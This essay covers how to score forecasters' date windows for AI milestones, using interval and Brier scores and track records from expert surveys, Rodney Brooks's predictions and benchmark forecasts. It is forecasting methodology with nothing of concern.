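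The ten-point penalty gives forecasters a reason to be honest. Suppose a forecaster considers moving an early edge from 2028 to 2029. The narrower window saves one point for certain, but it adds ten if the milestone arrives by the end of 2028. The move is worthwhile only if the forecaster thinks the chance of that is less than one in ten, in which case 2028 wasn't their true early edge. The same argument works at the late edge. Statisticians call a score *proper* if forecasters can't expect to improve it by saying something they don't believe.

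Intervals can score better even when their coverage is worse. Bracher and colleagues compare two models that forecast influenza in the 2016/2017 American season. The models' 80% intervals were about equally wide, but one model's contained 88% of the outcomes and the other's contained all of them. The second model was further from the intended 80% but scored better because it incurred no penalties. An analyst should therefore report coverage with the score, and average the width, early penalties and late penalties separately to show where a poor score comes from.

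Long-range forecasts can also dominate an average score. A miss of thirty years on a distant milestone adds a 300-point penalty, more than a forecaster could gain from careful work on a dozen near ones. Bracher and colleagues suggest also averaging the scores for each time horizon separately.

### Scoring a window with no late edge

The interval score can't be computed if the forecaster wouldn't be surprised by "never", because a window without a late edge has no finite width. If the milestone never arrives, there is also no year to put in the formula. Even a window with a late edge then never gets a final score, since the penalty grows by ten points every year after that edge.

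The half of the score that depends on the early edge can be calculated once that edge has passed, even if the milestone hasn't arrived. It adds one point for each year later the edge is set, and subtracts ten for each year the milestone arrives before it. For example, if two forecasters give early edges of 2028 and 2031 and the milestone hasn't arrived by the end of 2031, the second scores three points more than the first. If the milestone arrives in 2029, the second gains three points for the later edge but loses 20 because the milestone came two years before it, and so scores 17 points less than the first.

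To test the rest of the forecast, an analyst can decide in advance on a few years to check and compute the *Brier score* for each. The score is (f − x)², where f is the forecast probability that the milestone has arrived by the end of that year, and x is 1 if it has and 0 if it hasn't. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, and a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about new nuclear powers in this way after 5, 10 and 25 years.

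Suppose Ines puts 20 of her hundred counters on "never". Combining this with her conditional window gives a probability for any year.

| By the end of | Her probability | Score if it arrives in year 7 | Score if it never arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 5 | 24% | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Year 10 | 41% | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Year 25 | 67% | 0.11 | 0.45 |

Every cell has a definite value, including those for a milestone that never arrives. But the score requires a probability for each fixed year, which the earliest and latest dates alone don't provide. The analyst has to fit a curve to those dates or ask Ines for the probabilities directly.

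Scoring can reintroduce the bias towards early arrivals. Suppose an analyst wants scores for year 10, but some of the interviews took place only five years ago. If the analyst keeps the milestones from those interviews that have already arrived and drops those that haven't, the recent group contains only arrivals. Kvamme and Borgan (2019), in *The Brier Score under Administrative Censoring*, show that a forecaster would then get the best score for that group by calling every arrival certain. In their data on customers of a music streaming service, a method that overestimated how many people would cancel scored better at the longest horizons. They propose scoring year 10 using only cases with ten years of follow-up, whatever the outcome.

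The Brier score measures both calibration and *refinement*, which is how well the forecaster separates events that happen from those that don't. Someone who gives every milestone the same probability, equal to the share that happen, is perfectly calibrated but can't tell an easy milestone from a hard one. In the nuclear forecasts, specialists scored 0.034 on average and other forecasters 0.057. Calibration was nearly the same for both, at 0.002 and 0.003, so a test of calibration alone would have missed almost all of the specialists' advantage.

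### How many milestones it takes

If a forecaster gives twenty independent windows that each have an 80% chance of holding, about sixteen should hold, with a standard deviation of 1.8, so a result of fourteen is unremarkable. A calibrated forecaster would get twelve or fewer only about 3% of the time, so an analyst might take that result as a sign of overconfidence. But a forecaster whose windows hold only 60% of the time would still pass this test in about two cases out of five, by getting thirteen or more.

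Counting early and late misses separately leaves even fewer misses in each count. A calibrated forecaster should have about two early misses in twenty windows, and has a 13% chance of four or more. An analyst would need about 86 milestones to have an 80% chance of noticing that the true rate is 20% instead of 10%.

These figures hold only if the milestones are independent, and AI milestones are not, because a better training method or many more chips can speed up progress on many tasks at once. As an extreme case, suppose there is a 10% chance of a breakthrough that would make all twenty milestones arrive before their early edges, and that without it none would arrive so soon. A forecaster who gives each milestone a 10% chance of arriving before its early edge would then be correct, but would seem too cautious if the breakthrough didn't happen and badly overconfident if it did.

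Real milestones are less tightly linked, but even a correlation of 0.2 between any two windows holding would raise the standard deviation for twenty windows from 1.8 to 3.9. The twenty would then provide about as much evidence as four independent windows. The nuclear forecasts had a related problem. Five of the 42 questions about the following 25 years had the answer "yes", but those five came from only three countries, because the researchers had asked about Pakistan and North Korea in both 1988 and 1997. Interviewing more people about the same milestones doesn't help either, since fifty forecasts of one robot cook still depend on a single event.

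When milestones are linked, a forecaster can also score well by gambling. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster can guess the result of one election and make every other political forecast fit that guess. Half the time, this forecaster will easily beat a calibrated rival. Similarly, someone who sets every AI window by assuming very fast progress might top a ranking after one year of fast progress.

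Medical statisticians can automatically correct a bound similar to a window's early edge. *Isotonic Survival Regression* (2026) describes this *lower prediction bound* as a time beyond which a person is expected to survive with at least a chosen probability. *Conformalized Survival Analysis* (Candès, 2021) gives a way to adjust the output of any survival model so that such bounds hold as often as they should. But the guarantee requires independent cases drawn from the same population, and AI milestones such as a robot cook and a theorem prover meet neither condition.

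An analyst can at least spread the interviews over several years and choose milestones from fields that have little in common. It also helps to compare forecasters on the same milestones, because a fast year then affects all the forecasters. The comparison could include a simple rule, such as giving each milestone a 7% chance every year.

### Wrong belief or wrong threshold

Suppose the record is long enough, and 25% of milestones have arrived before Marta's early edges. If her threshold is 10%, she has been badly overconfident. If it is just above 25%, her beliefs were accurate and the analyst misread the word "surprised". Her windows are the same in both cases, so the analyst can't tell which explanation is right by counting misses, however many there are. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* makes a similar point about old forecasts that came without stated confidence.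 If half of them came true, the forecaster did very well if they were 50% sure of each, but poorly if they were 90% sure.

The interviewer can separate the two by asking for a few explicit probabilities. For a random sample of the milestones, once Marta's window is on paper, the interviewer asks how likely she thinks the milestone is to arrive before the early edge, and how likely by the end of that year. Her threshold should lie between the two answers. For Ines it would lie between 7% and 13.5%. The interviewer can do the same at the late edge, and can use the bag of counters if Marta would rather not name percentages.

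| Stated chance of arrival before the early edge | Milestones that did arrive before it | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 25% | her beliefs |
| 25% | 25% | the assumed threshold |
| 17% | 25% | some of each |

The scale must allow small probabilities. Tetlock and colleagues let their forecasters choose only 0%, 10%, 20% and so on, and 65% of the answers were zero. On that scale, an interviewer couldn't tell a threshold of 2% from one of 4%.

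If Marta gives much lower probabilities at the early edge for theorem-proving software than for robot hands, the analyst should score the two groups separately.

A planner who only wants to use Marta's next window doesn't need to know the cause. If a quarter of her past milestones arrived before their early edges, the planner can assume about a one in four chance that the next one will too. Marta does need to know, because overconfidence is a reason to widen her windows, while a misread threshold is a reason for the analyst to change the percentages and leave her dates alone.

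## How date windows for AI have fared

Nobody has collected enough windows from interviews like Marta's to count how often a milestone fell outside its window. The closest records come from people who either gave dates by which a milestone had a stated probability of happening or claimed that it would not happen before a certain year. The most useful set is from 2016, so some of its latest dates have passed.

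### The survey of 2016

In May and June 2016, 352 machine-learning researchers answered the survey behind *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*. It covered 32 milestones, each considered by at least 24 of the researchers. Levermore (2023) listed the median answers to the fixed-probabilities questions, which put the chance of AI folding laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-shop employee at 10% after 2 years, 50% after 5.5 and 90% after 10. Taking the 10% and 90% years as the early and late edges gives a window of 2018 to 2026, with a threshold of 10%.

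These researchers had to answer in percentages and were not asked what would surprise them. Each edge of a window is also the median of many people's answers, so individual errors partly cancel out, and one person's windows would probably do worse.

In his Asterisk article, Scott Alexander compared the dates with what had happened by early 2023 and found their accuracy "mind-boggling". The researchers' 50% dates were too early for six milestones and too late for six, the even split expected of good medians. Only one milestone fell outside the range between its 10% and 90% dates. The researchers had been 90% sure that AI would beat the best human players at the video game Angry Birds by 2022, and it hadn't.

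One miss in 32 windows is weak evidence of accuracy, because a window cannot miss late until its late edge passes, and only three late edges had passed by early 2023. These were for Angry Birds, winning the World Series of Poker, and grouping unfamiliar objects into classes. One of the three windows missed, but three is too small a sample to show anything. The early edges are better evidence, because 28 of them had passed and, on Alexander's dates, no milestone had arrived before its early-edge year. If the 10% years were exactly right, about three of those 28 milestones should have arrived by then, and at most one did. A calibrated group would see one or no arrivals about one time in five.

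Levermore scored the same forecasts in February 2023. Since "feasible" allowed a laboratory up to a year to do the work, he compared the forecasts for 5.5 years after the survey with what laboratories had publicly shown by 6.5 years after it.

| Chance the researchers gave | Milestones | Reached, in Levermore's judgment |
|---|---|---|
| below 10% | 4 | 0 |
| 10% to 49% | 20 | 6 |
| 50% to 89% | 7 | 3 |
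| 90% or more | 1 | 1 |

The researchers had the overall pace about right. They expected about nine milestones to be met, and Levermore counted ten. Their Brier score was 0.21, against 0.25 for a forecaster who always says 50%. The score worsened to about 0.27 when Levermore made all their predicted waits 1.5 times as long, and to 0.29 when he shortened them by the same factor.

The researchers were less good at predicting which milestones would arrive. Someone who expected nine of the 32 to arrive, and so gave each a 28% chance, would have scored 0.22, almost as well as they did. Levermore's method was a little harsh on the researchers, because he counted any forecast between 10% and 49% as 10%. Four milestones that they gave at least an even chance had not arrived: StarCraft, Angry Birds, learning Atari games in twenty minutes, and folding laundry. Six that they gave less than an even chance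 had arrived, including writing simple Python programs, transcribing speech and answering open-ended questions. Levermore concluded that AI had moved faster than the researchers expected in text and code, and more slowly in games and robotics. These errors cancelled out in the total number of milestones.

The score also depends on who judges the milestones. In the comments on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a forum copy of Levermore's post, one reader planned to reject the verdict on speech transcription. The same reader reported that Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts would reject the verdicts on Python and on sorting long lists, because the survey had asked for a particular kind of method. Rejecting all three would leave seven milestones instead of ten but improve the Brier score to 0.16, because Levermore had scored two of the three as 10% forecasts.

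The verdict on writing a good school history essay has the opposite effect. Alexander counted this milestone as reached in 2023. Levermore did not, although he wrote under another copy of the post that he thought GPT-4 met the test. Accepting Alexander's verdict would worsen the score to 0.24, almost as much as stretching every wait by a fifth, which takes it to 0.25.

### The survey of 2022

Grace's team asked the same questions again in the summer of 2022, and the researchers' forecasts were much less accurate than before. Alexander found that nine of the milestones had happened by early 2023, all before the new 50% dates. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so soon.

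Three of the nine milestones had already been reached before the survey. In 2019 a poker program called Pluribus beat professional players, including a World Series of Poker champion, but the researchers surveyed in 2022 did not expect AI to be good enough to win the World Series until 2027. Grace had kept such milestones on the list to match the first survey, and respondents who knew they had already been reached may have assumed they had misunderstood the question.

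The other six are a fairer test. ChatGPT, which came out about three months after the survey closed, met five of them. The researchers had expected those five to take between four and ten years.

"Eight out of nine" still exaggerates the failure, because any milestone that had arrived by early 2023 was bound to be an early one. A fair count includes all 29 milestones that were still outstanding when the survey began, according to Alexander's dates. At least five of them (17%) arrived before their early edges, compared with the three or so expected at a 10% threshold. Even if the milestones were independent, a calibrated group would have five or more early misses about one time in six, and these five were hardly independent, since one product met them all. But they arrived within months of the survey, before most of the other early edges had passed, so the count may still rise.

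Alexander suspects that the researchers were expressing how far away a milestone felt rather than estimating its date. If "hard but not impossible" always feels six years away, researchers will name 2022 when asked in 2016 and 2028 when asked in 2022. If the milestone then arrives in 2023, the first answer is off by one year and the second by five, though both came from the same habit. Over the six years between the surveys, the typical milestone's predicted date moved three years later, half the shift expected if the researchers had always given the same distance. The date for the school essay moved from 2023, the year Alexander thinks AI managed it, to 2025.

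Marta may have the same habit. If her earliest date is three years away in 2026 and still three years away in 2029, with no bad news about robots in between, her window is better evidence of how a hard problem feels to her than of when anyone will solve it.

The researchers' dates have moved both earlier and later from survey to survey. In the 2019 survey reported in *Forecasting AI Progress*, several near-term milestones had earlier dates than in 2016. By 2022 the dates had generally moved later. Grace and colleagues found that between 2022 and October 2023, a period that included ChatGPT's release, the dates moved earlier for 21 of the 32 milestones and later for 11. On average they moved one year earlier. But of the 18 tasks they compared with the 2016 survey, 15 still had later dates.

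### The 2016 list in late 2026

Nine of the 2016 forecasts have now reached their 90% dates.

| Milestone | Window | Status in early 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2017 to 2021 | reached in 2019 |
| Group unfamiliar objects into classes | 2018 to 2022 | reached in 2021 |
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2018 to 2022 | not reached, a late miss |
| Learn to sort very long lists | 2019 to 2026 | reached in 2022 |
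| Answer simple factual questions better than an expert | 2019 to 2026 | reached in 2022 |
| Do phone banking as well as human operators | 2019 to 2026 | not reached |
| Beat the best StarCraft players | 2018 to 2026 | not reached |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes' play | 2018 to 2026 | not reached |
| Fold laundry | 2018 to 2026 | not reached |

Levermore's and Alexander's verdicts stop in early 2023, so the last four milestones may have arrived since. The number of late misses is therefore between one and five out of nine, while a 10% threshold allows about one. The word "feasible" makes this range hard to narrow, because laboratories may be able to win at StarCraft and Angry Birds but have lost interest in trying.

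The early edges most at risk of proving too late are in mathematics. In 2016, the researchers gave AI a 10% chance of matching the best entrants in the Putnam, a contest for undergraduate mathematicians, by 2031. By 2022, the median date for the same milestone was 2027. AI has since improved quickly at mathematics. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the best score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard problems, rose from 2% in late 2024 (24% if OpenAI's o3 is included) to 40.7% a year later. It now seems very likely that an AI will match the top Putnam entrants before 2031, which would make this window an early miss.

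### Rodney Brooks's dates

The roboticist Rodney Brooks has kept the record that most resembles a set of date windows. On 1 January 2018 he published dates for self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050. "NET 2028" means no earlier than 2028, which is an early edge, and "BY 2031" means no later than 2031, which is a late edge. "NIML", for "not in my lifetime", means not before 2050, so it is also an early edge.

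Brooks attached no probabilities to these dates, so we don't know what probability threshold he used. He also chose the events himself, often in response to other people's promises, and he judges his own predictions. In Marta's case, the interviewer would choose the milestone and name the judges before Marta answered.

In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judged that his predictions had held up well, though he had been a little too optimistic. He found his optimism ironic because many readers in 2018 had thought him very pessimistic. That summer, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he retired the long tables and settled seven more predictions ahead of their dates. This left 19 open, five of them marked NIML ("not in my lifetime").

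A NET date is wrong only if the event happens before it. Once the named year begins without the event, the prediction stays correct even if the event never happens. Brooks gave NET 2032 for people on Mars using cargo sent ahead of them and NET 2036 for a permanent colony there. He now thinks both dates were "wildly optimistic", yet he expects to mark them "not wrong". He also gave NET 2027 for electric cars reaching 30% of American car sales. Their share in 2025 was below 8.5%, so that prediction is safe too, though he suspects the date was far too early.

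A long run of correct NET ("no earlier than") dates therefore shows only that the dates were not too late. They could all be decades too early. Even Brooks sometimes treats his NET dates as best guesses. He gave NET 2030 for an expensive robot that can find its way around almost any American home, and he writes that this date is "in real danger" because nobody has demonstrated such a robot in a laboratory. But by his own definition, slow progress makes a NET date more likely to be correct.

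Only a few entries have both kinds of date and so form a window.

| Event | Window | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| An agreed "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | 2023, by Brooks's count |
| People launched into orbit on an American rocket | 2019 to 2021 | SpaceX did it in 2020 |
| Paying passengers on suborbital flights more than once a week | 2022 to 2026 | late miss |
| A major city bans human drivers from a sizeable area | 2027 to 2031 | open |
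| Dexterous robot hands generally available | 2030 to 2040 | open |

Brooks counts large language models as the next big thing he had predicted, though he admits he had no idea in 2018 what it would be. These models are a form of deep learning, so a strict judge could refuse to count the prediction as correct.

Brooks's prediction about suborbital flights missed for reasons that a forecaster could hardly have foreseen. Of the two companies that sell such flights, Virgin Galactic last flew in June 2024 and then stopped to build new vehicles. Blue Origin announced in late 2025 that it would expand from one launch site to three, which left Brooks a slim chance of being right. Then NASA's new head confirmed that he would let Blue Origin compete to land astronauts on the Moon, and at the end of January 2026 the company paused its suborbital flights for two years to concentrate on that. Brooks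 comments that outside events happen all the time and usually cause delay. Marta's late edge therefore has to allow for a gripper company deciding to make something else, as well as for the difficulty of holding an onion.

Brooks also settled two robotics predictions, both dated "no earlier than 2028", about eighteen months early. One was for a robot that physically helps elderly people with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed. The other was for a robot that carries a parcel from the van to inside the front door. He has seen no reliable demonstration of even one of the tasks in the first prediction, and no plausible demonstration of the second. He thinks both are still much further away than 2028.

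### Hemming and hawing

Some events happen in a form that nobody quite predicted. Brooks uses the label "hemming and hawing" for those that seem to have happened much sooner than he said but are not what people had promised.

Brooks's main example is the driverless taxi. In 2018 he predicted that a driverless taxi service taking passengers between any two points in a major American city, even within a restricted area, would arrive no earlier than 2032. Waymo appears to run such a service in several cities. On a plain reading, his date was at least six years too late. Brooks objects that people still help the cars. Remote staff can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light, and gig workers close doors that passengers leave open. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, cars sent staff so many requests to confirm what to do at dark signals that the requests piled up, and stationary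 cars blocked intersections.

Brooks makes a similar argument about flying cars. He predicted that any American with enough money would be able to buy one no earlier than 2036. In March 2026 the head of one company told him that it had sold six single-seat electric aircraft to wealthy customers for four million dollars each. Brooks doesn't count them because he meant a vehicle that could also drive on a road, and these have no wheels.

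Brooks has a fair case on the taxis, since companies in 2018 were promising cars that drove themselves. But he decided what his words meant after seeing what happened, and in both examples his reading saved an earliest date that would otherwise have failed. He is sometimes stricter with himself. When he judged his prediction of NET 2028 for driverless taxis in fifty large cities, he agreed to count cars with remote helpers, which made the prediction more likely to fail. It still held, in his view, because Waymo served five major cities in 2025 and planned to reach only ten in 2026. The robot cook test avoids some of this trouble by saying "without human help", though its judges would still have to decide whether a remote worker who answers one question about the oven is helping.

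Software milestones can also be disputed, so people who gave a date window for one may disagree about whether it has arrived. The Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters when AI would beat them on ForecastBench, a continuing test of forecasting skill (Good Judgment, *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, 2026). In July 2026 the Institute reported that AI models had matched the superforecasters. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) disputes how much this proves. On questions taken from prediction markets, forecasters are given the current market price, and Dominus found that no forecaster with enough results to test had reliably beaten it.

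### Carlini's ranges

Some evidence about ranges is available before the outcome is known. In *You should forecast the future of AI*, Carlini (2024) put about thirty questions to his readers, half of which called for a range that the reader was 90% certain would contain the answer. He promised to email participants each January from 2026 to 2030 about how accurate their predictions had been so far.

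For one question, readers predicted how the best AI system would rank in a well-known programming contest by 2027, giving the lowest and highest percentages of human participants they thought it would beat. Carlini (2025), in *AI forecasting retrospective*, looked at the answers when it was too early to grade them and found that at most half of the readers could be right, whatever the result.

The ranges overlapped so little that many had to miss, whatever the result. Suppose five readers say 60% to 85% and five others say 90% to 99%, so no result can fall within more than five of the ranges. If everyone's 90% ranges were calibrated, 90% of them would contain the answer on average.

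Carlini reports that his readers were overconfident on every question, so bad luck is a poor explanation for an upper limit set too low on one of them. They could have answered 0% to 100% but chose narrow ranges. He also says that OpenAI's o3 model, announced weeks after he published the questionnaire, probably already beat the forecasts of more than 90% of participants, which would mean many of the lower ranges could no longer be right.

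These ranges differ from Marta's window because they concern quantities on a fixed date and because the questionnaire named the percentage. But an interviewer can use the same check on windows. If fifty forecasters give windows for the robot cook and no year lies inside more than 25 of them, at least half of the windows will miss. If the same thing happens for milestone after milestone, the forecasters as a group can't be achieving 80% coverage, and the interviewer knows this before any of the milestones has been reached.

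### Forecasts of a year or so

The most recent tests are of forecasts of scores instead of dates. The table gives the median forecast in each case.

| Forecast | Median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro Hard (difficult programming), 2026 | 14% | at least 33% |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | at least 3.1 hours |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research), end of 2025 | 1.10 | 1.13 |
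| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use), end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity), end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software), end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Yearly revenue rate of three AI companies, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The first two rows come from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. By the time the Institute published these figures, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had scored 33%, about five years earlier than the median expert expected.

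One reader pointed out that the test set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2's score of 33% means it solved five, and the forecast of 14% means about two. When the question was asked, the best models had solved one problem each and three between them. GPT-5.2 clearly beat the forecast, but by about three problems.

In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, superforecasters and the public to forecast METR's 80% time horizon at the end of the year. This is the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, and it was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Experts forecast 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This was already above the public's forecast for December and close to the experts' forecast.

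Epoch AI analysed the remaining forecasts, which 421 people made around the end of 2024. Most worked or studied in AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Even this group underestimated revenue by almost half and progress in cybersecurity by 20 points. It overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, as did *AI 2027*, which predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025. The best score at that time was 74.5%, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

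Earlier contests show more clearly that forecasters tended to underestimate AI progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment by a researcher named Steinhardt, who collected forecasts of benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. Results on MATH, a set of competition problems, were at the far upper end of the forecasters' ranges. In the second year, the machine-learning researchers were better calibrated, but the superforecasters still expected too little. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, however, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, though not all of these were about AI.

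Most of these figures can't show that an earliest date was wrong, because an outcome can beat the median forecast without having seemed unlikely. Steinhardt's experiment comes closest to showing this, because he had people's full ranges and the results fell at the far end of them.

### Which edges failed, and why

The early edges that failed were for answering questions and similar work with text, and those for mathematics probably failed too. The late edges that failed were for a video game and for spaceflight, and those for laundry and phone banking are still in doubt. The pattern seems to have more to do with where AI companies put their effort than with whether a task involves software or robots, since Angry Birds and StarCraft are both software. The companies spent heavily on language models, which improved at many written tasks at once, but there was little money in winning at Angry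 Birds.

The choice of questions explains part of the pattern. People build benchmarks for skills at which AI is starting to improve, so milestones taken from benchmarks tend to arrive early. Brooks chose technologies that enthusiasts were promising within a few years, and these tend to arrive late. Neither list shows how well a forecaster would do on milestones chosen at random.

The early misses also come from very few events. At least five of those in the 2022 survey came from the release of ChatGPT, and Steinhardt's results cover almost the same years. The surprises on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel came from two models released within about six months of each other. If each burst of progress counts as one event, the evidence that people set their earliest dates too late comes from two or three events rather than a dozen.

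The late failures are fewer but less connected. A rocket company's decision to go to the Moon had nothing to do with whether AI could learn Angry Birds, so a forecaster with one late miss in each field has learned about two separate causes of delay. Five early misses from ChatGPT may show only that someone underestimated language models in the summer of 2022.
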